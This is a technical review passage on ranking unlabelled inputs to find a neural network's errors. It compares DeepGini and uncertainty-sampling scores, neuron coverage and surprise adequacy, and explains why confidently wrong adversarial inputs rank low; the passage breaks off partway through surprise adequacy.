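# Activation-based test prioritisation, active learning and confident errors on adversarial inputs

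## Ranking unlabelled inputs to save labels

Test input prioritisation is a way of testing a neural network when most of the available test inputs have no labels. Software scores each unlabelled input using the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process the input, then sorts the inputs so that those the network gets wrong should come near the top. People label the inputs in that order until the budget runs out. Active learning, which is older, scores unlabelled inputs in much the same way but uses the new labels to train the model.

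### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of $C$ classes. A deep neural network does this in layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function $g$:

$$x^{(l)} = g\left(W^{(l)}x^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

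The entries of $x^{(l)}$ are the activations of layer $l$. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their activations form an internal description of the input. In a well-trained network, inputs of the same class tend to have similar activations in the late hidden layers.

The last layer produces one raw score $z_c$ for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

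$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

For instance, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest value. People call these values probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that a model is right 67% of the time when its largest value is 0.67.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest probability. Crossing it changes the predicted label. The gap between the top two probabilities is zero on the boundary and usually small close to it, so testers treat a small gap as a sign that an input is near the boundary. This sign is rough because the probabilities change faster in some regions than in others.

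### Why labels are the main cost

In this setting, a fault is an input that the model under test misclassifies, so recognising one requires knowing the right answer. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) points out that the right answer usually has to come from a person, because if a program could supply it reliably, there would be no need for the network. But inputs themselves are plentiful, since deployed systems record them continuously and automatic generators can produce as many as needed.

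The effort needed to label data varies a great deal by task. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking up speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking up individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long. Labelling mentions of genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires biologists with doctorates. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that several annotators may also have to check each other's work.

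One model that Li and colleagues test reads house numbers from street images. It gets 95.37% of 26,032 images right, which leaves about 1,200 faults. Labelling images at random would find roughly one fault for every 22 labels, while a perfect ranking would put the faults first, so that each of the first 1,200 labels would find one.

### Two procedures

Test input prioritisation works on a model that has finished training and stays fixed throughout:

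1. Run the model on every input in the unlabelled pool and record the activations of interest.
2. Compute a score for each input from those activations, with a higher score meant to indicate a likelier fault.
3. Sort the pool by score, highest first.
4. Have people label inputs from the top of the list until the budget runs out, and count as a fault every input whose label differs from the model's prediction.

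The score cannot use labels from the pool, because the tester is trying to limit how many are needed. A related task, test input selection, requires only a subset of a given size. Taking the highest-ranked inputs up to the labelling budget produces such a subset, so any prioritisation method can also be used for selection.

Pool-based active learning starts from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. The loop goes back to Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*:

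1. Train a first classifier on the labelled set.
2. Apply the current classifier to every input in the pool and score each one with an acquisition function, the rule that determines which inputs are worth a label.
3. Have a person label the $b$ inputs with the highest scores.
4. Move those inputs from the pool to the labelled set and train a new classifier on everything labelled so far.
5. Return to step 2 while the person is willing to go on.

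One round of this loop is the same as prioritisation until the inputs are labelled. The model is then retrained, so an active learner's scores go out of date after every batch, whereas a tester's list stays valid because the model does not change. Active learning also has a different goal, which is to get the labels that will most improve the next model. A tester, as Byun and colleagues put it, mainly wants to find fault-revealing inputs efficiently.

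### Uncertainty sampling and its three scores

Lewis and Gale coined the term "uncertainty sampling" for the version of the loop that queries the inputs the current classifier is least certain about. Their classifier had two classes, so these were the inputs with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. They tested it on the titles of news agency stories, using ten topics that each covered less than 0.5% of about 319,000 training titles. Each run started with three examples of the topic and added four labels in each of 249 rounds. Random sampling needed up to 500 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling to reach the same effectiveness.

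Part of that gain must come from the rarity of the topics, since a random sample of a few hundred titles may contain no examples of a topic that occurs once in a thousand. The advantage is smaller on balanced data. Settles trained a classifier to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in a collection with equal numbers of each. After 30 queries, accuracy was 0.81 with uncertainty sampling and 0.73 with random choice.

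With more than two classes, "least certain" can mean several things. Write $p_{(1)}$ for the largest predicted probability and $p_{(2)}$ for the second largest. Three scores are standard, here all written so that a higher value means less certainty:

$$\text{least confidence: } 1 - p_{(1)}(x)$$

$$\text{margin: } 1 - \left(p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)\right)$$

$$\text{entropy: } -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

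Least confidence depends only on the winning class. The margin score compares the winner with the runner-up and ignores the rest. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, takes in the whole distribution and is largest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes the three scores always produce the same order, because each of them falls steadily as $p_{(1)}$ rises from 0.5 to 1. Three classes are enough for them to disagree:

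| Predicted probabilities | Least confidence | Margin score | Entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| B: 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| C: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The margin score ranks A first because two of its classes are almost tied. The other two scores rank B first because its probability is more spread out. All three rank C last, so if C is a fault, a tester won't see it early.

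In 1994, Lewis and Gale compared uncertainty sampling to an existing strategy of training on misclassified examples. They remarked that with unlabelled data "we must use the classifier itself to guess" which examples the classifier gets wrong. A test prioritiser makes the same guess, but a tester finds out directly how often it was right.

### Measuring an order

The usual measure of a test order is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD, which researchers took over from conventional software testing. For $N$ inputs of which $M$ are faults, with $TF_i$ the position of the $i$-th fault in the list,

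$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \dots + TF_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

For ten inputs with two faults, the APFD is $1 - 3/20 + 1/20 = 0.90$ if the faults come at positions 1 and 2. It is $1 - 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85$ if they come at positions 1 and 3, and $1 - 19/20 + 1/20 = 0.10$ if they come at positions 9 and 10. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

Even a perfect order has an APFD of only $1 - M/(2N)$, which is 0.90 in the example and 0.75 when half of the inputs are faults. An APFD of 0.70 is therefore mediocre for a model that is nearly always right but close to the best possible for one that is wrong half the time. Comparing scores from test sets with different error rates requires adjusting for this maximum.

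Two other measures are defined relative to a perfect order. RAUC, the ratio of areas under the curve, takes the curve of faults found against labels used and divides the area under it by the area for a perfect order. Test relative coverage divides the number of faults found within a labelling budget by the maximum possible, which is the smaller of the budget and the total number of faults.

For the three orders above, RAUC is 1.00, 0.95 and 0.16. A random order does not always score near 0.5. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), random ordering had a RAUC of 0.51 on ordinary handwritten digits and 0.92 on one set of adversarial images. When most inputs are faults, any order puts some near the front, so a high RAUC means little unless it is compared with the score for a random order.

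Test relative coverage matters most when the budget is small. *TestRank* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same formula under another name, gives the example of 10,000 inputs with 2,000 faults and a budget of 100 labels. Even a perfect method can find only 5% of the faults. The best and worst possible methods therefore differ by only five percentage points when measured by the share of all faults found, but they score 100% and 0% on test relative coverage.

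### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. A minimal-perturbation attack, such as the common Carlini–Wagner attack, looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces any wrong label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) writes this as minimising $\|\delta\|_p$ subject to $\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y$, where $x$ is the original input, $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$, $y$ is the true class and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a measure of size. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change and raises the model's loss, its penalty for a wrong answer, as far as that limit allows. A common example is projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss. Liu and colleagues run it for ten steps with a limit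 of 8/255, so that no colour value in the image moves by more than 8 levels out of 255. Because a minimal-perturbation attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label, it tends to end just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class leads narrowly. A fixed-budget attack continues after the label flips, and *AttackBench* (2024) describes it as maximising confidence in a wrong class. The result is often a confident error, in which the model gives the wrong class a high probability. Byun and colleagues mention an altered image that any person would take for an ostrich and that a network can label a panda with 99% confidence.

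### Two questions

Activation-based rankings use either a network's outputs or its hidden layers. Output-based rankings count as activation-based because softmax probabilities are the activations of the last layer. DeepGini, for example, scores an input by one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. Hidden-layer rankings use measures such as neuron coverage, which records which units an input activates, and surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual an input's hidden activations are compared with those of the training data.

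The two procedures are similar, so which of these rankings are the same as an acquisition function from active learning? Existing theory about when uncertainty sampling succeeds would also apply to those rankings. If a ranking puts uncertain predictions first, what does that theory imply for adversarial inputs on which the model is confidently wrong, and do the experiments confirm this?

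## Rankings computed from the model's output probabilities

Testers commonly rank inputs by one of four scores computed from the softmax probabilities. *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, by Bao, Sha and colleagues, lists them as MaxP, Margin, Entropy and DeepGini. The first three are the standard scores of uncertainty sampling. DeepGini has a different origin but is closely related to them.

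### Two names for the same score

The test selection paper *DeepGD* (2023) defines MaxP as one minus the largest class probability, which is the least confidence score. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, call the same score Vanilla Softmax. Bao and colleagues rank inputs by the largest probability itself, lowest first, which produces the same order.

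Weiss and Tonella call the margin score the prediction-confidence score. Bao and colleagues call it Margin and describe it as a popular metric from active learning. Entropy has the same name in test prioritisation and active learning.

Despite this overlap, researchers test the scores as separate methods. All four are among the 23 baselines in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (September 2026), and three are among the nine in *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025). Such sets of baselines are less varied than they look. *TopoMap* (2025) groups the four as uncertainty estimates that use only the softmax layer and therefore work only for classifiers.

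### DeepGini

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that two random draws from a bag of shapes are more likely to match when the bag is purer. If the bag holds equal numbers of triangles and circles, two shapes drawn with replacement match with probability $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If 90% of the shapes are triangles, the probability rises to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

Feng and colleagues treat the network's output as such a bag, with the class probabilities as the proportions of each shape. Their score is the probability that two draws disagree, a quantity that statisticians call Gini impurity:

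$$\text{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x)^2$$

Inputs can be ranked by the Gini impurity of the model's output probabilities, which is one minus the sum of their squares. The reasoning is that when one class has nearly all the probability, no other class comes close, so the prediction is more likely to be right. For example, the outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) score 0.64, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.34, and a tester would label the inputs in that order.

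The paper proves that the score has a single maximum, where all classes are equally probable. Rewriting the sum of squares shows why:

$$\text{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{C} - \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(p_c(x) - \frac{1}{C}\right)^2$$

The last term is the squared distance between the model's output and the uniform distribution. DeepGini therefore ranks inputs by how close their outputs are to uniform.

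Feng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy has the same maximum as their own score and is "almost equivalent" to it. They prefer their score because its rationale needs only basic statistics, while entropy needs information theory, and because squares take less computation than logarithms.

Neither reason matters much in practice. Weiss and Tonella found that DeepGini and entropy took the same time to rank a test set, between one and three seconds depending on the dataset, and most of that was presumably spent running the network. They also show that MaxP, which is simpler than either, has the same single maximum. The margin score is the exception, since it reaches its highest value whenever the top two classes tie, whatever probabilities the other classes receive.

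In the original experiments, Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with rankings based on neuron coverage and surprise adequacy, using two networks on each of four image collections. For one network on ordinary handwritten digits, DeepGini had an APFD of 0.984, rescaled so that a perfect order scores 1, while the best of the other rankings reached 0.658. This is strong evidence for using the output probabilities. It doesn't show whether squaring them is better than taking their logarithms or using only the largest, because DeepGini was the only output-based score tested.

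### Why two classes give one order

The three older scores give the same order when there are only two classes, and so does DeepGini. Let $q$ be the larger probability, so that the other is $1-q$ and $q$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The scores become:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{least confidence (MaxP):}\quad & 1-q \\
\text{margin:}\quad & 1-(q-(1-q)) = 2(1-q) \\
\text{DeepGini:}\quad & 1-q^2-(1-q)^2 = 2q(1-q) \\
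\text{entropy:}\quad & -q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)
\end{aligned}$$

The derivatives of the four scores with respect to $q$ are $-1$, $-2$, $2-4q$ and $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. All four are negative when $q$ is between 0.5 and 1, so every score falls as $q$ rises. The scores therefore all rank inputs in the same order, from smallest $q$ to largest, with ties between inputs that have the same $q$.

APFD depends only on the order of the inputs, so it must also be the same for all four scores. Weiss and Tonella measured identical values on IMDB film reviews, which have two classes. With two classes, an active learner would also send the same inputs for labelling whichever score it used.

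The scores still differ. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) compares entropy in bits with twice the DeepGini score, so that both have a maximum of 1. The two curves are very similar, but at $q = 0.9$, for instance, entropy is 0.47 and the doubled DeepGini score is 0.36. A tester who labels every input above a fixed threshold, instead of working down a list, would need a different threshold for each score.

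### How the scores differ with three classes

With three classes, the largest probability no longer determines the other two, and any two of the four scores can disagree:

| Predicted probabilities | Least confidence | Margin score | Entropy (natural log) | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.742 | 0.510 |
| 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.550 | 0.825 | 1.069 | 0.646 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 0.688 | 0.495 |
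| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.560 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.819 | 0.465 |

The margin score ranks (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) above (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), while least confidence, DeepGini and entropy rank it below. Least confidence ranks (0.55, 0.45, 0) above (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), but DeepGini reverses that order because the second output is spread over more classes. Even DeepGini and entropy can disagree, as DeepGini ranks (0.55, 0.45, 0) above (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and entropy ranks it below.

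These examples all involve hesitant predictions. When the model is confident, DeepGini has little room to differ from least confidence. Write $r = 1 - p_{(1)}$ for the probability left over after the top class. For $r$ up to 0.5,

$$2r - 2r^2 \;\le\; \text{DeepGini} \;\le\; 2r - \frac{C}{C-1}\,r^2$$

DeepGini equals the lower limit when one other class has all the leftover probability, and the upper limit when all the other classes share it equally. If $r$ is small, $r^2$ is much smaller, so both limits are close to $2r$.

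DeepGini and least confidence differ mainly in how they order the inputs on which the model is least confident, which are near the front of both lists. With ten classes, DeepGini can move an input with a top probability of 0.95 ahead of one that least confidence ranks higher only if the other input's top probability is between about 0.949 and 0.95. An input with a top probability of 0.60 can overtake others whose top probability is as low as 0.50.

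Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that the scores may differ only minimally on some image datasets, such as the ten-class CIFAR-10, because the uncertainty usually involves only a few classes.

### DeepGini as a forecast of the model's own loss

The Brier score is a loss, or penalty for a bad prediction, that grew out of checking weather forecasts. To compute it, write the true class $y$ as a vector $e_y$ with a 1 in position $y$ and 0 elsewhere, then take the squared distance between this vector and the predicted probabilities:

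$$\|p - e_y\|^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c^2 - 2p_y + 1$$

The score is 0 for a prediction that is certain and right, and 2 for one that is certain and wrong.

Before anyone labels the input, $y$ is unknown. The model does supply a probability for each possible $y$, so one can average the Brier score using those probabilities as weights:

$$\sum_{y} p_y\,\|p - e_y\|^2 = \sum_c p_c^2 - 2\sum_y p_y^2 + 1 = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

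DeepGini equals the average of the Brier scores for each possible correct class, weighted by the model's probability for that class. For the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the Brier score is 0.26 if the first class is correct, 0.86 if the second is and 1.26 if the third is. The weighted average is $0.6 \times 0.26 + 0.3 \times 0.86 + 0.1 \times 1.26 = 0.54$, which matches the DeepGini score given above.

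Two of the other scores come from the same calculation, each with a different loss. Hofman and colleagues derive entropy from the log loss, $-\log p_y$, and least confidence from the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) listed all three pairs of loss and score four years before DeepGini appeared.

| Name in testing | Name in active learning | Loss that the score forecasts |
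|---|---|---|
| MaxP, Vanilla Softmax | Least confidence | Zero-one loss |
| Entropy | Entropy | Log loss |
| DeepGini | Gini impurity | Brier score |
| Prediction-confidence score, Margin | Margin | None |

The margin score does not fit this pattern, because it isn't the expected loss of the best possible prediction under any loss function. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* calls this expected loss "generalized entropy". The generalized entropy of the average of two distributions is at least the average of their generalized entropies, since a forecaster who doesn't know which distribution applies can do no better than one who does. But (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both have a margin score of 1, while their average, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), has a margin score of 0.75.

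A tester counts wrong answers, which is zero-one loss, so the best order puts the inputs with the highest chance of error first. If the model's probabilities were right, that chance would be exactly $1 - p_{(1)}$, and MaxP would be the best of the four scores. DeepGini instead gives the error rate of a classifier that picks its answer at random according to $p$. For (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) this rate is 56%, but the real classifier always picks the top class and would be wrong only 40% of the time. For (0.55, 0.45, 0) it would be wrong 45% of the time, so that input should come first, but DeepGini puts it second.

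Hofman and colleagues similarly prove that, for models that may decline to answer when uncertain, the uncertainty score should match the loss that the task measures. In their test of a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on the CoverType dataset, the choice of score mattered most under zero-one loss. The proof does not establish which score finds faults soonest when the model's probabilities are wrong, as a neural network's often are.

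### What "the model's own" means

The averages above use the model's probabilities in two places: as the prediction to be scored, and as the odds of each possible answer. If the model is wrong about an input, its forecast of its own loss is wrong too. Let $t$ be the vector of true class probabilities for the input. The expected Brier score is then

$$\sum_y t_y\,\|p-e_y\|^2 = \text{DeepGini} + 2\sum_c p_c\,(p_c - t_c)$$

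The last term is the forecast's error. It is zero when $p = t$, and large and positive when the model gives a high probability to a class that is in fact unlikely.

Bao and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that a network labelled a bird with 99% probability. The DeepGini score must be about 0.02, however the remaining 1% was split among the other nine classes. The actual Brier score is at least 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. Ranking by DeepGini, MaxP, entropy or the margin score would place this fault near the bottom of a tester's list.

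Feng and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption, that similar probabilities across classes signal an error, is "not necessarily true", because a network can give a wrong class a higher probability than the right one.

With labelled data, a tester can measure the model's error instead of predicting it. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) scores training examples by the distance between $p$ and the true label vector, averaged over several training runs. This distance is the square root of the Brier score. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of the CIFAR-10 training images did not reduce test accuracy. The horse would have a high score. A tester can't compute this score for an unlabelled input. DeepGini uses the model's own probabilities in place of the missing label.

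### The link to expected gradient length

The same identity connects DeepGini to an existing acquisition function. Training usually lowers the log loss, $-\log p_y$, by adjusting the weights using its gradient, the vector of its derivatives. In terms of the raw scores $z$ that go into the softmax, the loss is $-z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the true class, so the gradient with respect to $z$ is $p - e_y$. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) uses the same form to score training examples for a language model.

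The squared length of this gradient is the Brier score, and its average over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities is DeepGini. A high DeepGini score therefore means that a label drawn this way would, on average, produce a large gradient with respect to the raw scores.

Expected gradient length is an acquisition function that ranks inputs by how much their labels would change the model. Since the label is unknown, it averages over the possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities. According to *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022), the original version averaged the length of the gradient, and later work used the squared length.

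DeepGini matches the squared version exactly if the gradient is taken with respect to the raw scores. An active learner would normally take it with respect to the weights. For the last layer, where $z = Wh + b$ and $h$ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, the average squared length is

$$\text{DeepGini}(x)\,\left(1 + \|h(x)\|^2\right)$$

The two rankings agree if every input's hidden activations have the same norm, but can differ otherwise. An input with a DeepGini score of 0.30 and $\|h\|^2 = 24$ gets $0.30 \times 25 = 7.5$ in the other ranking, while one with a DeepGini score of 0.50 and $\|h\|^2 = 9$ gets only $0.50 \times 10 = 5$. Earlier layers add further factors.

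The original, unsquared version can also rank inputs in a different order from DeepGini. DeepGini gives (0.65, 0.175, 0.175) a score of 0.516 and (0.55, 0.45, 0) a score of 0.495, so it ranks the first input higher. Their average unsquared lengths are 0.651 and 0.700, which puts the second input first.

### Does a shared formula make a shared method?

One could object that formulas often turn up in unrelated fields. Decision tree algorithms use Gini impurity to choose how to split the data, but sharing the formula doesn't make DeepGini a kind of decision tree.

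Testing and active learning share a formula, and they also follow the same steps until the model is retrained. If a tester and an active learner have the same model, pool, score and budget, they will label the same inputs in the first round. Any theoretical result about which inputs uncertainty sampling selects in a single round therefore also applies to the tester's list.

Feng and colleagues attribute DeepGini's usefulness for retraining to active learning theory, which they describe as preferring inputs near the decision boundary. They leave out the details because "it is not our contribution". They treat a high DeepGini score as equivalent to being near the boundary. This equivalence holds with two classes, where the outputs closest to a tie score highest, but not with three. DeepGini ranks (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) below (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), even though the first is almost a tie between the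 top two classes.

Results about what happens after the first round don't transfer as easily. A tester never retrains the model, so a proof that uncertainty sampling reaches a given accuracy with few labels doesn't directly show how many faults the tester will find. DeepGini's success at finding faults also doesn't show that it chooses good training data.

A large gradient means that a label would change the model, but the change might not be an improvement. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* compares the squared version of expected gradient length with expected information gain, the amount by which a label should reduce uncertainty about the weights. Under the paper's approximations, twice the expected information gain is at most the expected squared gradient length plus a constant. This bound limits the information gain when the expected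 gradient is short, but a long gradient doesn't guarantee that a label will reduce the uncertainty at all.

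## Rankings computed from hidden activations

A network with ten classes has ten output probabilities but may have thousands of hidden neurons, whose values make up the activation vectors. Two inputs with the same output probabilities can therefore have very different activations. Hidden-layer rankings are meant to use this extra information. Most are based on either neuron coverage, which adapts an idea from conventional software testing, or surprise adequacy, which compares an input's activations with those of the training data.

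### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by the share of the program's lines that it runs. This works badly for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. Let $\phi(x,n)$ be the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and let $N$ be the set of all neurons. An input covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a threshold $t$. The neuron activation coverage (NAC) of a set of inputs $T$ is the share of neurons that at least one input covers:

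$$\text{NAC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \phi(x,n) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks.

A single threshold discards most of what a neuron's output contains. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, first record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. They then define several finer measures:

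- K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's training range into $k$ equal sections and gives the share of all $k|N|$ sections that the inputs reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) gives the share of the $2|N|$ range limits, one lower and one upper per neuron, that the inputs go beyond.
- Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) does the same for the $|N|$ upper limits only.
- Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) gives the share of neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one input.

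Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and $k$ is 5. Test outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 fall in two of the five sections. An output of 12 falls in none of them but exceeds the upper limit.

Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023, adds up the absolute variances and covariances of the neurons in each layer, so it grows as the activations spread out. It uses no thresholds or sections. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra tests can lower it. If a neuron's outputs are +10 and −10, their variance is 100, but adding +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's creators avoid this by counting an input only if it raises the total. The result then depends on the order of the inputs, by up to 10.42% in the 2026 paper's experiments. Neural Coverage also cannot score inputs one at a time, because a single input has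 no variance.

### Turning coverage into an order

Coverage describes a set of inputs, so testers need a way to turn it into a ranking. Feng and colleagues took two methods from conventional testing. The total method sorts inputs by the coverage each achieves alone. The additional method starts with the same first input, then repeatedly picks the input that covers the most neurons not yet covered. Once no remaining input adds coverage, it orders the rest by the total method.

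| Input | Neurons covered | Place by total method | Place by additional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 7, 8 | 4 | 4 |

The additional method moves C ahead of B because C covers three new neurons and B covers none.

The total method barely works with some of the measures. Under TKNC, every input covers exactly $k$ neurons in each layer, so all inputs tie. Under KMNC, an input reaches one section of each neuron, so it scores $1/k$. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) point out in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that the score is lower only if some neurons leave their training range. The total method would therefore rank the inputs with the most unusual activations last.

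The additional method soon runs out of neurons to cover. Feng and colleagues ran it on the 10,000 MNIST test images with a network of 258 neurons. For NAC with a threshold of 0.75, the first 22 images matched the coverage of the whole set. For one version of NBC, five images were enough. For KMNC with 1,000 sections, matching it took 8,814 images, but the ranking took more than nine hours, compared with half a second for DeepGini.

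These ties make the APFD values from that experiment hard to interpret. On the rescaled APFD that Feng and colleagues used, a random order scores about 0.5. NBC and SNAC scored between 0.637 and 0.639 at every setting, even where all 10,000 images together exceeded fewer than 1% of the limits. Nearly all the images must have tied in those cases, so the score probably reflects the order in which they were stored. TKNC scored 0.023, which means almost all the faults came last. Yet its coverage was complete after at most 86 images, and a random order of the rest would have scored about 0.5. The results show that these measures can't sort the images, but provide little evidence about whether coverage is related to errors.

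### The additional method and core-set selection

Active learning has a close relative of the additional method. When a learner asks for many labels at once, the most uncertain inputs are often similar to one another, so some of the labels are redundant. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead choose a core-set, a subset that represents the whole pool. They look for a labelled set $s$ that makes the covering radius as small as possible:

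$$\delta(s) = \max_i \min_{j \in s} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

Sener and Savarese compute the distance $\Delta$ between two inputs from the activations of the final fully connected layer. The covering radius is the largest distance from any input in the pool to its nearest labelled neighbour.

Their justification is a bound on the loss. If the trained model has zero loss on the labelled inputs, and both the loss and the true class probabilities change gradually from one input to another, then with high probability the average loss over the whole pool is at most a constant times the radius $\delta(s)$, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A new label improves this bound only if it reduces the radius. The theorem uses distances between the inputs themselves, so using distances between activations is a practical substitution.

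Finding the smallest radius is computationally hard, but a greedy rule finds one at most twice as large. It repeatedly adds the input farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. If the pool has activations 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and 0 already has a label, the rule picks 10 and then 2.

Both this rule and the additional method give an input less priority once a similar one is on the list. DeepGini does not, so it would put ten near-copies of an uncertain image next to each other. Neither greedy method uses the predicted probabilities, and Sener and Savarese state that theirs uses no uncertainty information.

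The two methods measure novelty differently. The additional method considers neurons one at a time. In the table above, an input that covers neurons 1 and 6 adds no coverage after A and C, even if no earlier input activated both together. Core-set selection could still pick it, because its activation vector may be far from those of A and C. Core-set selection also takes into account the inputs that already have labels, including the training set. The additional method, as Feng and colleagues describe it, does not, so it may begin with images that closely resemble the training data.

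In active learning terms, the additional method is a form of diversity sampling. It may help a tester find several different kinds of fault, but its design gives no reason to expect faults to rank near the top of the list.

### Why many active neurons need not mean a mistake

The total method with NAC puts the inputs that activate the most neurons first. In the last hidden layer, this can be the opposite of what a tester wants. The raw scores are $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the vector of activations in that layer. Suppose $b$ is zero and input B has exactly twice the activations of input A, all of them positive. B then covers at least as many neurons as A, and its raw scores are twice as large. If A has scores of 2, 1 and 0, B has scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the top probability is 0.67 for A and 0.87 for B. The total method would rank B ahead of A if B covers more neurons, while DeepGini would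 rank B behind A.

An image may activate many neurons because it is a clear example with many recognisable features. This may help explain why NAC with a threshold of 0.75 scored only 0.385 in Feng and colleagues' experiment, worse than a random order. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that some classes have higher coverage by default. A ranking by total coverage would therefore partly sort the inputs by class, whether or not the predictions are right.

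The early case for coverage relied largely on adversarial images. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images to 10,000 test images and found that coverage generally rose. In one digit-recognition network, NBC went from 9.1% to 16.2%. But these measures can never fall when a set grows, so 10,000 new images of any kind could have raised them.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the relationship more directly. They modified two standard attacks to spread activation more evenly across the neurons, which raised coverage, and generated 2,095 sets of 100 images. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images the model got wrong. Only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative.

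Other studies also cast doubt on coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier methods found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which retraining on tests with higher coverage did not improve the models correspondingly.

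Most of this evidence concerns sets of generated images, so it applies only indirectly to ranking natural inputs. But the 2026 review by Kim and colleagues gives a more general reason to distinguish coverage from fault-finding. In conventional software, a single test that reveals a fault usually covers less of the program than a broad set of ordinary tests that reveals none.

### Surprise as low density

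Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy because coverage gives little information about individual inputs. They start with the activation trace $\alpha(x)$, the vector of activations that an input $x$ produces in the neurons of interest. An input is surprising if its trace is unlike those of the training data.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures this with a kernel density estimate. The method places a small bell-shaped bump on the trace of each training example and averages the bumps. The result is high where training examples are crowded together and low where they are rare. For an input that the model assigns to class $c$, the estimate uses only $T_c$, the training examples that the model also assigns to $c$:

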